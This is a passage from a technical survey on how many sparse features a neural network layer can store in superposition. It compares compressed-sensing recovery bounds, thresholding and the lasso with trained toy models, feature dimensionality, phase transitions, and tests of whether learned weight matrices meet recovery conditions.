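A frame with 50 directions in 25 dimensions has μ = 1/7, so the limit is k = 3. With three active features, the readout is at most 3/7 for an inactive feature and at least 5/7 for an active one. With four, an inactive feature's readout can rise to 4/7 and an active one's can fall to 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to separate them. Even so, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with six active features that the same frame recovers perfectly with a threshold of 6/7.

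The three directions at 120 degrees are an exception because m = d + 1. All their inner products are negative, so interference can never raise an inactive feature, and the readout recovers the support up to k = 2 instead of 1.

For Gaussian dictionaries, the worst-case guarantee holds for k up to order √(d/log m), and is unlikely to extend beyond order √d for any such dictionary. The constants make the gap between these bounds wide. With d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1 million features, the limit on k is between 2 and 215.

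Ivanitskiy and colleagues compare the difference between √d and d/log m to one that Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon described for compressed sensing in 2012. These formulas can be misleading at the size of current layers, however, because the typical-case bound grows faster but has a smaller constant. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, Vompa's bound covers 26 active features on typical inputs, while an ideal equiangular frame would cover 32 on all inputs. At 100,000 dimensions, the typical-case bound covers about 650 active features, compared with 167 for the ideal frame.

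Both parts of this work use each feature's direction as its probe. Borobia and colleagues allow any probe and any threshold. They solve one linear program per feature to find the largest k at which some probe and threshold separate all cases where the feature is active from all cases where it is inactive. For the three directions at 120 degrees, this largest k is again 2, so no other probe would do better.

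### How the error measure changes the answer

A linear readout can look useless by one measure and nearly perfect by another. Suppose a layer with d = 15,300 dimensions represents m = 1,000,000 binary features along random directions, and each feature is active with probability 0.0001. The interference on each feature has a variance of about 0.0065, while the feature's own variance is only 0.0001. The squared error is therefore 65 times the feature's variance, and R² is about −64. Optimising the probes for squared error doesn't help much. Shi and colleagues show that for independent features of equal variance, the best linear readout leaves (m − d)/m of the total variance unexplained, so the average R² is at most d/m, or 0.015 here.

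A threshold at 1/2 still identifies all active features on about 99 percent of inputs. Almost all of the squared error comes from small nonzero estimates for the 999,900 inactive features, which the threshold sets to zero. Two studies of the same layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one scores probes by R² and the other by correct detection.

When m = d², the bound by Borobia and colleagues simplifies to an average squared interference of at least 1/(d + 1) between pairs of features. With 1,000 dimensions and a million features, a single active feature therefore disturbs the readouts of the others by about 0.03 on average, whatever probes are used. No linear map can remove this error, but it is small enough for a threshold to filter out. By Vompa's bound, thresholding recovers up to six active features on 99 percent of inputs at this size.

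Borobia and colleagues also state a typical-case limit of order d/log d for threshold recovery. Their simulations are consistent with this limit but can't confirm the logarithm, because they cover only four widths and a straight line fits almost as well (R² of 0.964, compared with 0.988 for d/log d).

The k² and k results are consistent because the k² results hold for every input, while the k results hold only for most inputs. In the typical-case results, the constant factor depends on the allowed error, and the number of dimensions needed ranged from 9,300 for detecting equal features to 382,000 for estimating their values to within 0.1.

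### One-step thresholding and the lasso

In statistics, the same comparison is between one-step thresholding and the lasso, a version of basis pursuit for noisy data. The lasso minimises the squared distance between Ax and y plus a multiple of the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. A standard algorithm for it works like approximate message passing without the old-residual term, and stopping after the first pass gives a one-pass readout. Later passes first subtract the part of y that the current estimate accounts for.

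The subtraction matters most when the active features have very different values. In one pass, the interference on each feature has a size of about √(x₁² + … + xₘ²)/√d, so the strongest features contribute most of it and can hide the weakest. Suppose 50 of the 100 active features have the value 1 and the other 50 have the value 0.1. We can tell 0.1 from 0 only if the interference stays below 0.05, which by Vompa's argument requires about 772,000 dimensions. Without noise, the boundary for basis pursuit stays at 1,310 dimensions.

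If all active features have the same value, thresholding and the lasso both need a number of dimensions proportional to k times a logarithm, so they differ only by a constant factor. Thresholding also does nearly as well as the lasso when the activations are very noisy. A probe picks up both noise and interference, and the lasso can remove only the interference, which hardly improves the result when the noise is much larger.

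### The running example

For a million features with 100 active, the results so far give the following numbers of dimensions.

| Decoder | Inputs covered | Error allowed | Dimensions | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any stable decoder, by the formula k ln(m/k) | All | Proportional to the noise | 921 | Guessed to be 1 |
| Basis pursuit with a Gaussian dictionary | Typical | None, without noise | About 1,300 | Calculated |
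| One-pass linear readout with random directions | Typical, with 1 percent failures | 1/2 per feature | About 15,300 | Proved sufficient |
| One-pass linear readout with the best dictionary, by the formula (k²/log k) log(m/k) | All | A fixed tolerance | About 20,000 | Guessed to be 1 |

The figures 921 and 20,000 depend on a guessed constant, so they show only how the requirement scales. The 20,000 figure is less reliable because the proof behind its formula doesn't cover k = 100 with a million features. At a tolerance of 1/2, the simpler argument puts the true requirement above 9,700, and a suitable equiangular frame would bring it below about 39,000.

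The last two rows have similar values only because of the chosen k. With 200 active features, the typical-case bound doubles to about 30,600, while the formula for all inputs more than triples to about 64,300.

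## How many features per dimension do trained toy models hold, compared with the bounds?

The bounds so far apply to designed or random dictionaries. The toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 instead learns its dictionary during training. Its features are artificial and therefore known, so we can count how many a layer stores and compare that number with the bounds.

### The model

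The input x is a list of m independent features. Each is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The layer stores them in d dimensions as y = Ax, and the output is x̂ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b). Because the same matrix writes and reads the features, each feature's direction is also its probe. Training adjusts A and the biases b to minimise the average of

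I₁(x₁ − x̂₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + Iₘ(xₘ − x̂ₘ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Elhage and colleagues first consider the same network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves like

sum of Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² over all features + sum of Iⱼ(aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j

The first sum falls when the network stores a feature as a direction of length one, and the second rises when directions overlap. A linear network can't lower its loss by storing more than d features, so it stores only the d most important ones.

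The ReLU changes this balance. If only one feature is active, a negative inner product between its direction and another feature's causes no error, because the ReLU sets the other feature's output to zero. A negative bias does the same for small positive inner products. As p falls, inputs with several active features become rare, so overlap causes less error.

### Counts in small networks

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model stored only the two most important ones, along perpendicular directions. When each feature was active with probability p = 0.2, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At p = 0.1 it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

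In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, a single active feature with the value 1 gives its two neighbours a readout of 0.31 and the other two features a readout of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readouts, and a negative bias reduces the positive ones. The bias also lowers the active feature's output, and training compensates by making the vectors slightly longer than 1.

Larger networks behaved similarly. One had five dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When the features were dense, the network stored only the five most important. As p fell, the less important features began to share dimensions first, and eventually all the features did.

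The largest of these experiments had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of stored features by adding the squared lengths of all the feature directions, since the squared length is near 1 for a stored feature and near 0 for a dropped one. As p fell, the count levelled off at one feature per dimension and later at two, where the features form opposite pairs. For a given p, doubling d doubled the count.

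This method measures only the lengths of the directions and does not test whether the decoder can recover the features. It is also only an approximate count of directions, because a network that compensates for a negative bias has squared lengths above 1.

### Feature dimensionality

To find out how much of the layer each feature occupies, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

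Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / (sum of (âᵢ·aⱼ)² over all features j)

where âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length one. The sum includes feature i itself, so a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others has Dᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair, each feature has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. For three directions at 120 degrees, each has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

In the networks with 400 features, the dimensionalities clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to a tetrahedron, a triangle, an opposite pair, a pentagon and a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees). Each fraction is the number of dimensions in a group divided by the number of features that share them. A 30-dimensional layer contains many such groups, all perpendicular to each other. For example, when five features share three dimensions, three of them form a triangle with 2/3 each and the other two form a pair with 1/2 each, instead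 of all five getting 3/5.

The dimensionalities can't add up to more than d. In a comment published with the paper, Fred Zhang connects them to the leverage score, which is the largest value of

(aᵢ·z)² / (sum of (aⱼ·z)² over all features j)

over all vectors z of length one. Setting z = âᵢ gives Dᵢ, so Dᵢ is never larger than the leverage score. Leverage scores add up to the rank of A, which is at most d.

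*Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy networks come close to this limit. It proves that if a network reaches the limit exactly, its features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces, and each group forms a tight frame within its subspace. In a tight frame of N vectors of equal length in s dimensions, each feature has a dimensionality of s/N, which explains the recurring fractions.

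Feature dimensionalities can add up to the limit even when the features can't be recovered. In a tight frame with a million directions of equal length in 4,096 dimensions, each feature has a dimensionality of about 0.004. The total is 4,096 whether ten or ten thousand features are active at once. Shi and colleagues call the same quantity feature capacity and classify it as purely geometric, because its definition doesn't involve a decoder or a measure of accuracy.

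### Turning the lower bound into an upper bound

A limit on recoverable features has to come from compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues prove that if the toy network reproduces its sparse inputs with small enough error, and A has the restricted isometry property, then d must be at least a constant times k log(m/k). The proof turns the network into a sparse-recovery decoder. The k largest outputs identify the support, and solving y = Ax on that support gives the exact values. The lower bound by Do Ba and colleagues applies to any such decoder.

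In the toy model k isn't fixed, so Elhage and colleagues set it to the average number of active features, pm. The bound becomes d ≥ Cpm ln(1/p), which limits the number of features per dimension to

m/d ≤ 1/(Cp ln(1/p))

For a given p, the permitted number of features is therefore proportional to d. If k stays fixed instead, *The Ball and the Box* gives a capacity exponential in d/k. The results differ because, at fixed p, each added feature raises the average number of active features.

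The proof does not give a value for C. The table uses C = 1 and compares the result with the exact boundary for basis pursuit, calculated for a Gaussian dictionary and nonnegative features like those in the toy model.

| Activation probability p | Features per dimension if C = 1 | Features per dimension for basis pursuit on typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| 0.01 | 22 | 19 |
| 0.005 | 38 | 33 |
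| 0.001 | 145 | 119 |

Setting C to 1 is therefore a reasonable guess for sparse features, though it slightly overstates how many features per dimension basis pursuit can recover. The guess fails for dense features because 1/(p ln(1/p)) never falls below 2.7, its value at p = 0.37, whereas the toy networks store only one feature per dimension when all features are active.

The small networks are a poor test of these numbers. At p = 0.1, the pentagon has 2.5 features per dimension, compared with 4.3 in the table, but the network had only five features to store. With 400 features in 30 dimensions, a network can't store more than 13.3 features per dimension, which is below the table's values for p = 0.01 and p = 0.001. A fair comparison requires far more features than the layer can hold.

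### The Persian rug

Large networks are simpler than small ones. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, trained networks with up to 8,192 equally important features. They let the reading matrix differ from the writing matrix and studied their product W, whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the effect of feature j on the readout of feature i.

As the networks grew, they came to treat all features alike. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of W were all about 1.29 and the biases all about −0.18. The off-diagonal entries looked like random noise, and their combined effect on each readout approached a Gaussian distribution. The error then depends only on the common diagonal entry, the common bias and the variance of this interference.

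Training can choose the first two freely, but W has rank at most d, and this limits the third. With the diagonal scaled to 1, Cowsik and colleagues proved that the variance of the interference is at least

(p/3 − p²/4)(m/d − 1)

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The formula is a relative of the Welch bound, and tight frames reach it.

To check that nothing else matters, they built a dictionary without training. They took d rows of an m-by-m Hadamard matrix, which gives a tight frame, and tuned only the diagonal scale and the bias. The resulting W has a fractal pattern, resembling a Persian rug, that trained networks lack. Its error still matched that of the trained networks almost exactly, so the exact values of individual weights had no effect on performance.

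With no dimensions, the mean squared error per feature is about p/3. Once d/m is much larger than p, the error falls to the order of p²m/d, ignoring logarithmic factors. The unexplained fraction of the feature's variance is then on the order of pm/d, or k/d. This fraction shrinks as the layer gets wider but doesn't reach zero while m is much larger than d.

The decoder causes this remaining error. In Donoho and Tanner's tests with the same kind of dictionary, basis pursuit was exact up to the Gaussian boundary. A ReLU readout receives only the sum of a feature's value and its interference, and can't separate the two. Cowsik and colleagues proved that replacing the ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately, or that discards some outputs, reduces the error by at most a constant factor. Most of the error is in the values of the active features, and much less comes from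 misidentifying which features are active.

### How many features a large network stores

In these symmetric solutions every feature has a direction. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that this holds only if the layer is wide enough. They trained the tied toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average, so p = 0.005. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had lengths near zero, although all the features had identical statistics. As the width increased, fewer features had near-zero lengths. From about 350 dimensions on, the network stored all the features with nearly equal lengths.

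That is about 29 features per dimension, compared with 33 for basis pursuit and 38 for the formula with C = 1. To count the stored features, Guo and colleagues square the sum of the feature directions' squared lengths, then divide by the sum of the lengths' fourth powers. If r directions have equal length and the rest have length zero, the result is r. Unlike the sum of squared lengths, this count doesn't change when all the directions grow by the same factor.

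Their theory also explains why the count is so close to the compressed-sensing formula. Dropping a feature costs an error equal to its variance, which we can take as 1. Storing it costs an error from interference, which grows with the number r of stored features. For very sparse features with uniformly distributed values, this error is about rp ln(1/p)/(2d). The total cost is then

r × rp ln(1/p)/(2d) + (m − r)

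and it is smallest at r = d/(p ln(1/p)), or at r = m if that is less. So the predicted number of stored features per dimension is 1/(p ln(1/p)), the same as the upper bound with C = 1.

The constant of exactly 1 is partly a coincidence, because it depends on how the feature values are distributed. The simplified formula predicts that more variable values require a wider layer, but in the experiments they required a narrower one. A numerical version of the theory, without the simplification for very sparse features, predicts the correct trend. There is better evidence that the required width grows in proportion to k log(m/k), since the measured transitions for different k lined up after Guo and colleagues divided the width by this quantity.

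The accuracy also differs greatly, even though the numbers match. At the predicted optimum, the error on a stored feature is rp ln(1/p)/(2d) = 1/2, so the network explains only half of the feature's variance. Evaluating the theory numerically for the experiment with 350 dimensions also gives an R² of about 0.5. With a Gaussian dictionary and the same features, basis pursuit would recover typical inputs exactly from about 307 dimensions.

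If a feature counts as recovered only when its R² is at least 0.9, the same theory requires roughly 1,500 dimensions for the 10,000 features. The toy network's decoder can then read about seven features per dimension, instead of the 29 obtained by counting every direction in the layer.

Above the transition, the average error falls in proportion to 1/d because the variance of the interference does. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) had predicted this. According to Guo and colleagues, it also found the same scaling with width in open-source language models. The scaling is consistent with superposition, but we can't infer from it how many features those models store, since layers with very different numbers of features can all have errors proportional to 1/d.

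### Why trained counts can differ from the bound

The lower bound by Do Ba and colleagues applies only to networks that recover every k-sparse input accurately. Training only requires a low average squared error, which allows more features. For example, storing two features in opposite directions lets a ReLU decoder recover rare features almost perfectly, but it does not recover every 2-sparse input accurately. The bound therefore does not strictly limit how many features a trained network can store.

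The one-pass decoder has the opposite effect, since it needs more dimensions than basis pursuit for the same accuracy. At 350 dimensions the two effects nearly cancel. The decoder leaves about half of the variance unexplained, but storing the features is still worthwhile under the squared-error objective.

Using the average number of active features in place of the actual number, which is random, also affects the comparison. In the network with 10,000 features, the number varies by about seven around its average of 50, and Guo and colleagues calculate that this variation slightly increases the error and therefore the width required. In the pentagon, the average, pm, is 0.5. About 59 percent of inputs have no active feature, 33 percent have one and 8 percent have more, so a bound based on k = 0.5 has no clear meaning.

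Unequal features usually lower the count, because the network gives more room to those that affect the loss most. Elhage and colleagues trained five features in two dimensions at p = 0.05 and then made one of them rarer. When it was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the pentagon changed to two opposite pairs and the network dropped the fifth feature. This happened even though the average number of active features had fallen, which should have made storage easier according to the formula. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in large networks. When feature frequencies were unequal but the average number of active features stayed the same, the network needed a wider layer to store all the features, although the total error was lower.

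Finally, training may not find the best arrangement. This is a serious problem in very small networks, where gradient descent has difficulty moving from one geometric arrangement to another, so Elhage and colleagues had to train several networks and keep the best. Poor training is unlikely to explain the result with 10,000 features, since ten runs from different starting points gave almost identical counts.

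All these networks have independent features. Correlated features arrange themselves differently, so the numbers don't carry over directly to natural data.

### Effective features in trained networks

In a real network neither the features nor their number is known. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number from a sparse autoencoder. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs, where a latent is one entry of the autoencoder's sparse list, and divide by the total for all latents. If qᵢ is the resulting share of latent i, the number of effective features is

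F = exp(−sum of qᵢ ln qᵢ)

F is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. It is 100 if 100 latents have equal shares, and much smaller if a few of them dominate. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into five dimensions. The autoencoders' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy networks' weights. The method can therefore detect which of these networks pack their features more densely, but the reference values also measure geometry, so the test doesn't show how accurately the features can be recovered.

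They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one early layer, 21,000 latents were active. The paper's text reports 5,600 effective features for that layer, but a figure caption gives 10,000, which it describes as 20 times the number of neurons. The lower count would be about 11 features per neuron.

Neither ratio can be compared directly with the toy model counts. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to store the features without interference, but F is based on entropy and can be lower than that number. For example, three independent features with shares of 98, 1 and 1 percent give an F of about 1.1, but reading out all three linearly without interference takes three dimensions. F also gives little weight to rare features, which superposition can store with the least interference.

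The feature count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a small network trained on parity problems, the count levelled off as the autoencoder grew if the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising, apparently because the autoencoder split single features into several latents. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured with identical settings rather than relying on absolute counts.

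One of their comparisons does agree with the theory. They compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which most features are active on every input. The effective number of features stayed at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting until the layer had only that many dimensions. Shrinking the layer below that size reduced the number and eventually made the networks fail. The networks never held more than one effective feature per dimension.

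## Are the sudden changes in toy models the same phase transition?

At the Donoho–Tanner curve, basis pursuit goes from almost always recovering x to almost never recovering it. Toy models can also change suddenly, when a small change in the data makes training settle on a different arrangement of feature directions, as when the pentagon changed to two opposite pairs. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that it "isn't immediately obvious" how to connect the two kinds of change, but called the parallel "suspicious". They used "phase change" for any discontinuous change, whereas the strict meaning in physics requires an infinitely large system.

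### The phase diagram for two features

When a model has more features than dimensions, training can drop a feature, give it its own dimension or make it share one. Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training models with two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's importance, I, from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the activation probability p of both features from 1 down to 0.01. When the features were dense, the more important one got the dimension. As p fell, the two features began to share it for some values of I.

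Comparing three possible pairs of weights for the two features, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), explains most of this diagram. As before, an active feature takes a random value between 0 and 1, with a mean square of 1/3. The comparison leaves out biases for now.

Dropping the second feature costs Ip/3 on average, and dropping the first costs p/3. With opposite weights, errors occur only when both features are active. If their values are 0.7 and 0.2, then y = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so both are wrong by 0.2, the smaller value. The smaller of two such random values has a mean square of 1/6, so sharing costs (1 + I)p²/6. This is the lowest of the three costs when

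p/(2 − p) < I < (2 − p)/p

At p = 0.5, the features share if I is between 1/3 and 3. At p = 0.1, they share if it is between 1/19 and 19.

At each boundary, two arrangements have the same loss. The lowest achievable loss therefore changes continuously, but its slope changes abruptly and the best weights jump, for example from (1, 0) to (1, −1). Physicists call this a first-order transition.

Elhage and colleagues repeated the experiment with three features in two dimensions, varying the importance I of the third. That feature can share a dimension with one of the others, giving a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, or the other two can share, giving a loss of p²/3. The second loss is smaller when I exceeds 1, so in this calculation the third feature gets its own dimension above I = 1 for every p below 1, whereas with two features in one dimension the corresponding boundary depends strongly on p.

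### McGrath's exact calculation

In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for every pair of weights in the two-feature model without biases and found another arrangement. If the features are dense and both important, the best weights are both close to 1/√2. Each output is then roughly (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the two features can't be distinguished from the output. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

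For equally important features, this arrangement has a loss of p/3 − p²/4. This is always lower than the loss from dropping one feature, p/3. It is also lower than the loss from opposite weights, p²/3, when p is above 4/7 (about 0.57). Allowing the opposite weights to be slightly longer than 1 raises this threshold to about 0.58. The average is a reasonable estimate for dense features because both are usually active. But a network with biases could store one feature and always output the mean value, p/2, for the other. This also gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4, so the confused arrangement beats a dedicated dimension here only because the calculation leaves out biases.

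The exact calculation also shows that the best weights change smoothly across some boundaries as the features become sparser, which McGrath gives as the reason for a blurred area where the phases meet. But the change between opposite and confused weights appears to be discontinuous, because the loss has two separate minima there.

Because there are two minima, training can also end in the worse one. Elhage and colleagues trained ten models for each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), which draws similar diagrams for networks with several sub-networks, keeps only the best of ten models.

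Insufficient training can even produce an apparent phase that disappears with more training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so no feature needs to share a dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition at p = 0.05, and about 82 percent at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

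Elhage and colleagues saw the loss fall in discrete steps during training, and McGrath suggests that the network may be moving from one minimum to another. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dynamical transitions, which occur as training proceeds, from Bayesian transitions, which occur when more data makes different weights the most probable. Neither is a change in whether a decoder can recover x with a given dictionary.

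### The kurtosis threshold

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, found an exact condition for sharing in a related model. Their network has to compute a single number, I₁x₁² + … + Iₘxₘ², instead of rebuilding the features. It does this by squaring the d coordinates of Ax, adding them up and adding a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. With the best constant, the expected squared error is

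(κ − 1) × sum of (‖aᵢ‖² − Iᵢ)² over all features + 2 × sum of (aᵢ·aⱼ)² over all pairs i ≠ j

Here κ is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. It is 3 for a Gaussian distribution and higher for a feature that is usually zero but occasionally large. The first sum measures how far each feature's contribution is from its correct size, and the second measures interference. The larger κ is, the less interference matters relative to the first sum.

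Scherlis and colleagues then asked how much the error falls when a feature gets a slightly larger share of a dimension. They measured this share with the feature dimensionality Dᵢ defined earlier. Once the lengths of the directions are optimal, the benefit per unit of dimensionality is

2(κ − 1)²Iᵢ² / (2 + (κ − 3)Dᵢ)²

If κ is above 3, the benefit shrinks as Dᵢ grows, so it can be better to divide dimensions among several features. If κ is below 3, the benefit grows, so a feature worth storing should get a whole dimension. The d most important features then get one dimension each, and the network drops the other features.

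In a toy model with six features and three dimensions, five features have an importance of 1 and the importance of the sixth varies. At κ = 18, the network drops the sixth feature if its importance is below about 0.18 and gives it a full dimension above about 2.1. Between these values, the feature's share of a dimension rises continuously. At κ = 3 or below, the share jumps from 0 to 1 when the importance passes 1. The phase diagram therefore has a line of jumps that ends at κ = 3, and the changes are gradual at higher κ. Scherlis and colleagues compare this end point to a critical point in physics, but note that the gradual changes are less smooth than in typical physical systems.

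So in this model, features that share dimensions don't change suddenly. In the model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the dimensionality stays close to 1/2 over a large region, where features form opposite pairs. Scherlis and colleagues also found that with six features in three dimensions, the Elhage model kept a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. This did not happen with six features in five dimensions.

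The simple loss comparison suggests why. Six features fill three dimensions exactly as pairs, so if one feature gets its own dimension, the network has to drop another or fit the other five into two dimensions. If it drops one, the boundary is again at I = (2 − p)/p, which is 199 at p = 0.01. With five dimensions, two other features can form a pair instead, and the boundary is at I = 1.

### Comparison with compressed sensing

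Guo and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 features that also has a transition, at the width where it starts to store every feature. This transition resembles the one in compressed sensing more closely than the jumps in small models do.

| | Basis pursuit | Toy models with a few features | Toy model with 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The ratios d/m and k/d | Sparsity and relative importance | Width and sparsity |
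| What changes | The probability of exact recovery | The arrangement with the lowest loss | The share of features stored |
| Dictionary | Fixed before decoding | Learned for each setting | Learned for each setting |
| What the change concerns | The whole vector x | One feature or a small group | All the features, on average |
| Effect of size | Gradual in small problems, sharper as m grows | Can be a true jump with only two features | Continuous, with a sharp bend only in the limit of large k, d and m |

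The sudden changes in toy models are a different phenomenon. They occur where two arrangements have equal loss, and both can still be decodable there. For example, at p = 0.1 and I = 1/19, a ReLU recovers rare features from opposite weights as well as it does at I = 1. That arrangement stops being the best only because the second feature is no longer important enough.

In the large network, the fraction of features stored reaches 1 without a jump. Physical systems often show large fluctuations near a continuous transition, but Guo and colleagues found only a mild increase in the variation between runs below the transition. Cowsik and colleagues found that increasing the network's size makes it more regular.

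In two further experiments, Guo and colleagues prevented the network from storing some features and dropping others. In one, they forced all directions to have the same length. In the other, they kept random directions fixed and trained only a common length and a common bias. This removed the transition in both experiments, but the loss still bent in a similar way as the width increased. In compressed sensing, by contrast, the transition exists because the dictionary is fixed and the decoder has to work with it.

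### Why the required widths grow at the same rate

Even so, the width at which the large network stores every feature grows in proportion to k log(m/k), like the number of measurements basis pursuit needs. The two probably scale alike because interference limits both. A ReLU readout with a negative bias works much like the first pass of approximate message passing. Before that pass, the estimate is zero, so the error is the whole signal, which is roughly the error the network would have if it dropped every feature. Storing all the features is therefore better than storing none if the first pass reduces the error. Message passing succeeds if later passes keep reducing the error to zero.

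Both conditions require a threshold high enough to suppress interference on the m − k inactive features, which is about √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations. This threshold also shifts the active values, producing an error on the order of k ln(m/k)/d times the error before the pass. In both cases, d therefore has to grow in proportion to k ln(m/k). But the toy network makes only one pass, so about half of each feature's variance is still missing at the network's transition.

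As a second interpretation, Guo and colleagues, citing Ivanitskiy and colleagues, suggest that the network stops storing every feature at the width where one thresholding step can no longer decode a fixed dictionary. The two widths grow at similar rates but are far apart. With 10,000 features, 50 of them active on average, the theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantees correct support recovery on 99 percent of inputs with at least about 5,800 dimensions, if coherence is negligible. Treating the interference as Gaussian lowers this to about 3,700. The trained network stores every feature with as few as about 350. Support recovery requires all 10,000 readouts to be right at once, while training only balances average errors.

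### Do the boundaries stay in place?

The basis pursuit boundary doesn't depend on the sizes of the active values, and it is the same for many kinds of random matrix. Toy-model boundaries do depend on those sizes. In the first example of two features in one dimension, where every active value was 1, sharing the dimension was better than guessing one feature's average only when p was below 1/3. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit is 4/7. For exponentially distributed values, sharing with opposite weights is better at every p below 1. Elhage and colleagues used evenly spread values, but they called that choice arbitrary and said that an exponential distribution would also be natural. Using one would have changed their diagram.

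The model of Scherlis and colleagues has a limited form of universality. Its loss depends on the features only through their variance and kurtosis κ, so all distributions with the same κ have the same phase diagram. But the sparsity at which the phase boundary falls still depends on the distribution of active values. If those values average zero, a sparse feature's kurtosis is their kurtosis divided by p, the probability that the feature is active. Sharing dimensions can reduce the loss when κ exceeds 3, which requires p below 1/3 for active values of 1 and −1, below 0.6 for values distributed uniformly around zero, and below 1 for Gaussian values.

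The boundary also moves in large networks, which can store every feature in a narrower layer when the active values vary more. Guo and colleagues tested this with 10,000 features, 16 of them active on average, and drew the active values from uniform distributions with a mean of 1 and different spreads. Multiplying all values by the same constant has no effect, because the biases can be scaled by the same factor. The experiment rules out strict universality, but it used only uniform distributions, so it doesn't show how far other distributions could move the boundary.

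Changing the dictionary matters much less, as Cowsik and colleagues showed with their Hadamard matrix. The interference is a sum of many small terms, as in approximate message passing, so only its variance matters. The settings differ in how they define success. Exact recovery treats large and small active values alike, while squared error gives more weight to large ones, so the distribution of values affects which features are worth storing.

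## Do the weight matrices that networks learn meet the recovery conditions?

A Gaussian dictionary almost certainly has the properties that recovery proofs rely on, but training doesn't guarantee them, so researchers have to check each learned dictionary individually. Some of the conditions are easy to check, while others are infeasible to check with any known algorithm.

### What a computer can check

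Computing coherence takes only one inner product per pair of columns, while the restricted isometry property (RIP) involves every group of s columns. For a million features with 100 active, s is 200, and there are about 10⁸²⁵ groups. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues, 2012) proves that no efficient test works for every matrix unless P = NP. Such a test would also solve the subset sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (2012) shows that even deciding whether any constant below 1 satisfies the RIP inequality is hard, because this depends on whether some group of at most s columns is linearly dependent.

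Approximate certification is also NP-hard, according to *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017). But the proof covers only approximation factors very close to 1, so an efficient test could still exist for much cruder approximations. The difficulty of certifying typical random matrices is also unknown.

Disproving RIP can be easy, because one group of columns that violates it is enough. For example, a single pair of unit-length columns with an inner product of 0.71 violates the 0.707 condition. If a matrix passes this pairwise test, researchers have to use weaker measurements.

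The mean squared inner product estimates the average interference in a one-pass readout. Duplicate columns barely change it. Suppose a dictionary contains 500,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, each appearing twice. Its mean squared inner product is only 0.4 percent higher than that of a million different random directions, but the dictionary's coherence is 1 and no decoder can tell the copies apart.

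Another option is to draw random groups of columns and compute their singular values, which show how much A stretches or shrinks vectors supported on each group. Every group gives a lower bound on δₛ, and many groups together show how much A distorts vectors with typical supports. But random sampling is unlikely to reveal rare problems. If each draw takes 200 columns out of a million, a particular bad pair appears together only about once in 25 million draws.

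Researchers can also test recovery directly by choosing a sparse x, computing y = Ax and running a decoder on y. The success rate applies only to that decoder and to inputs like the test signals. The test also assumes that activations have the form Ax.

For nonnegative features, Khodak (2018), in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, gives an exact test for one support S at a time. If the columns have no special alignments, nonnegative basis pursuit recovers every x with support S exactly when some vector h satisfies

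h·aᵢ = 1 for every i in S, and h·aⱼ < 1 for every other feature j

Geometrically, recovery requires a flat surface that contains all the active directions and leaves the other directions and the origin on one side. A linear program can find h or show that none exists. For the three directions 120 degrees apart with the first two active, h·a₁ and h·a₂ are both 1. The three directions add up to zero, so h·a₃ is −2, which puts a₃ on the same side as the origin, and recovery works. Each support needs its own linear program, so this test can cover a sample of real inputs but not all possible ones.

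### Toy models and tight frames

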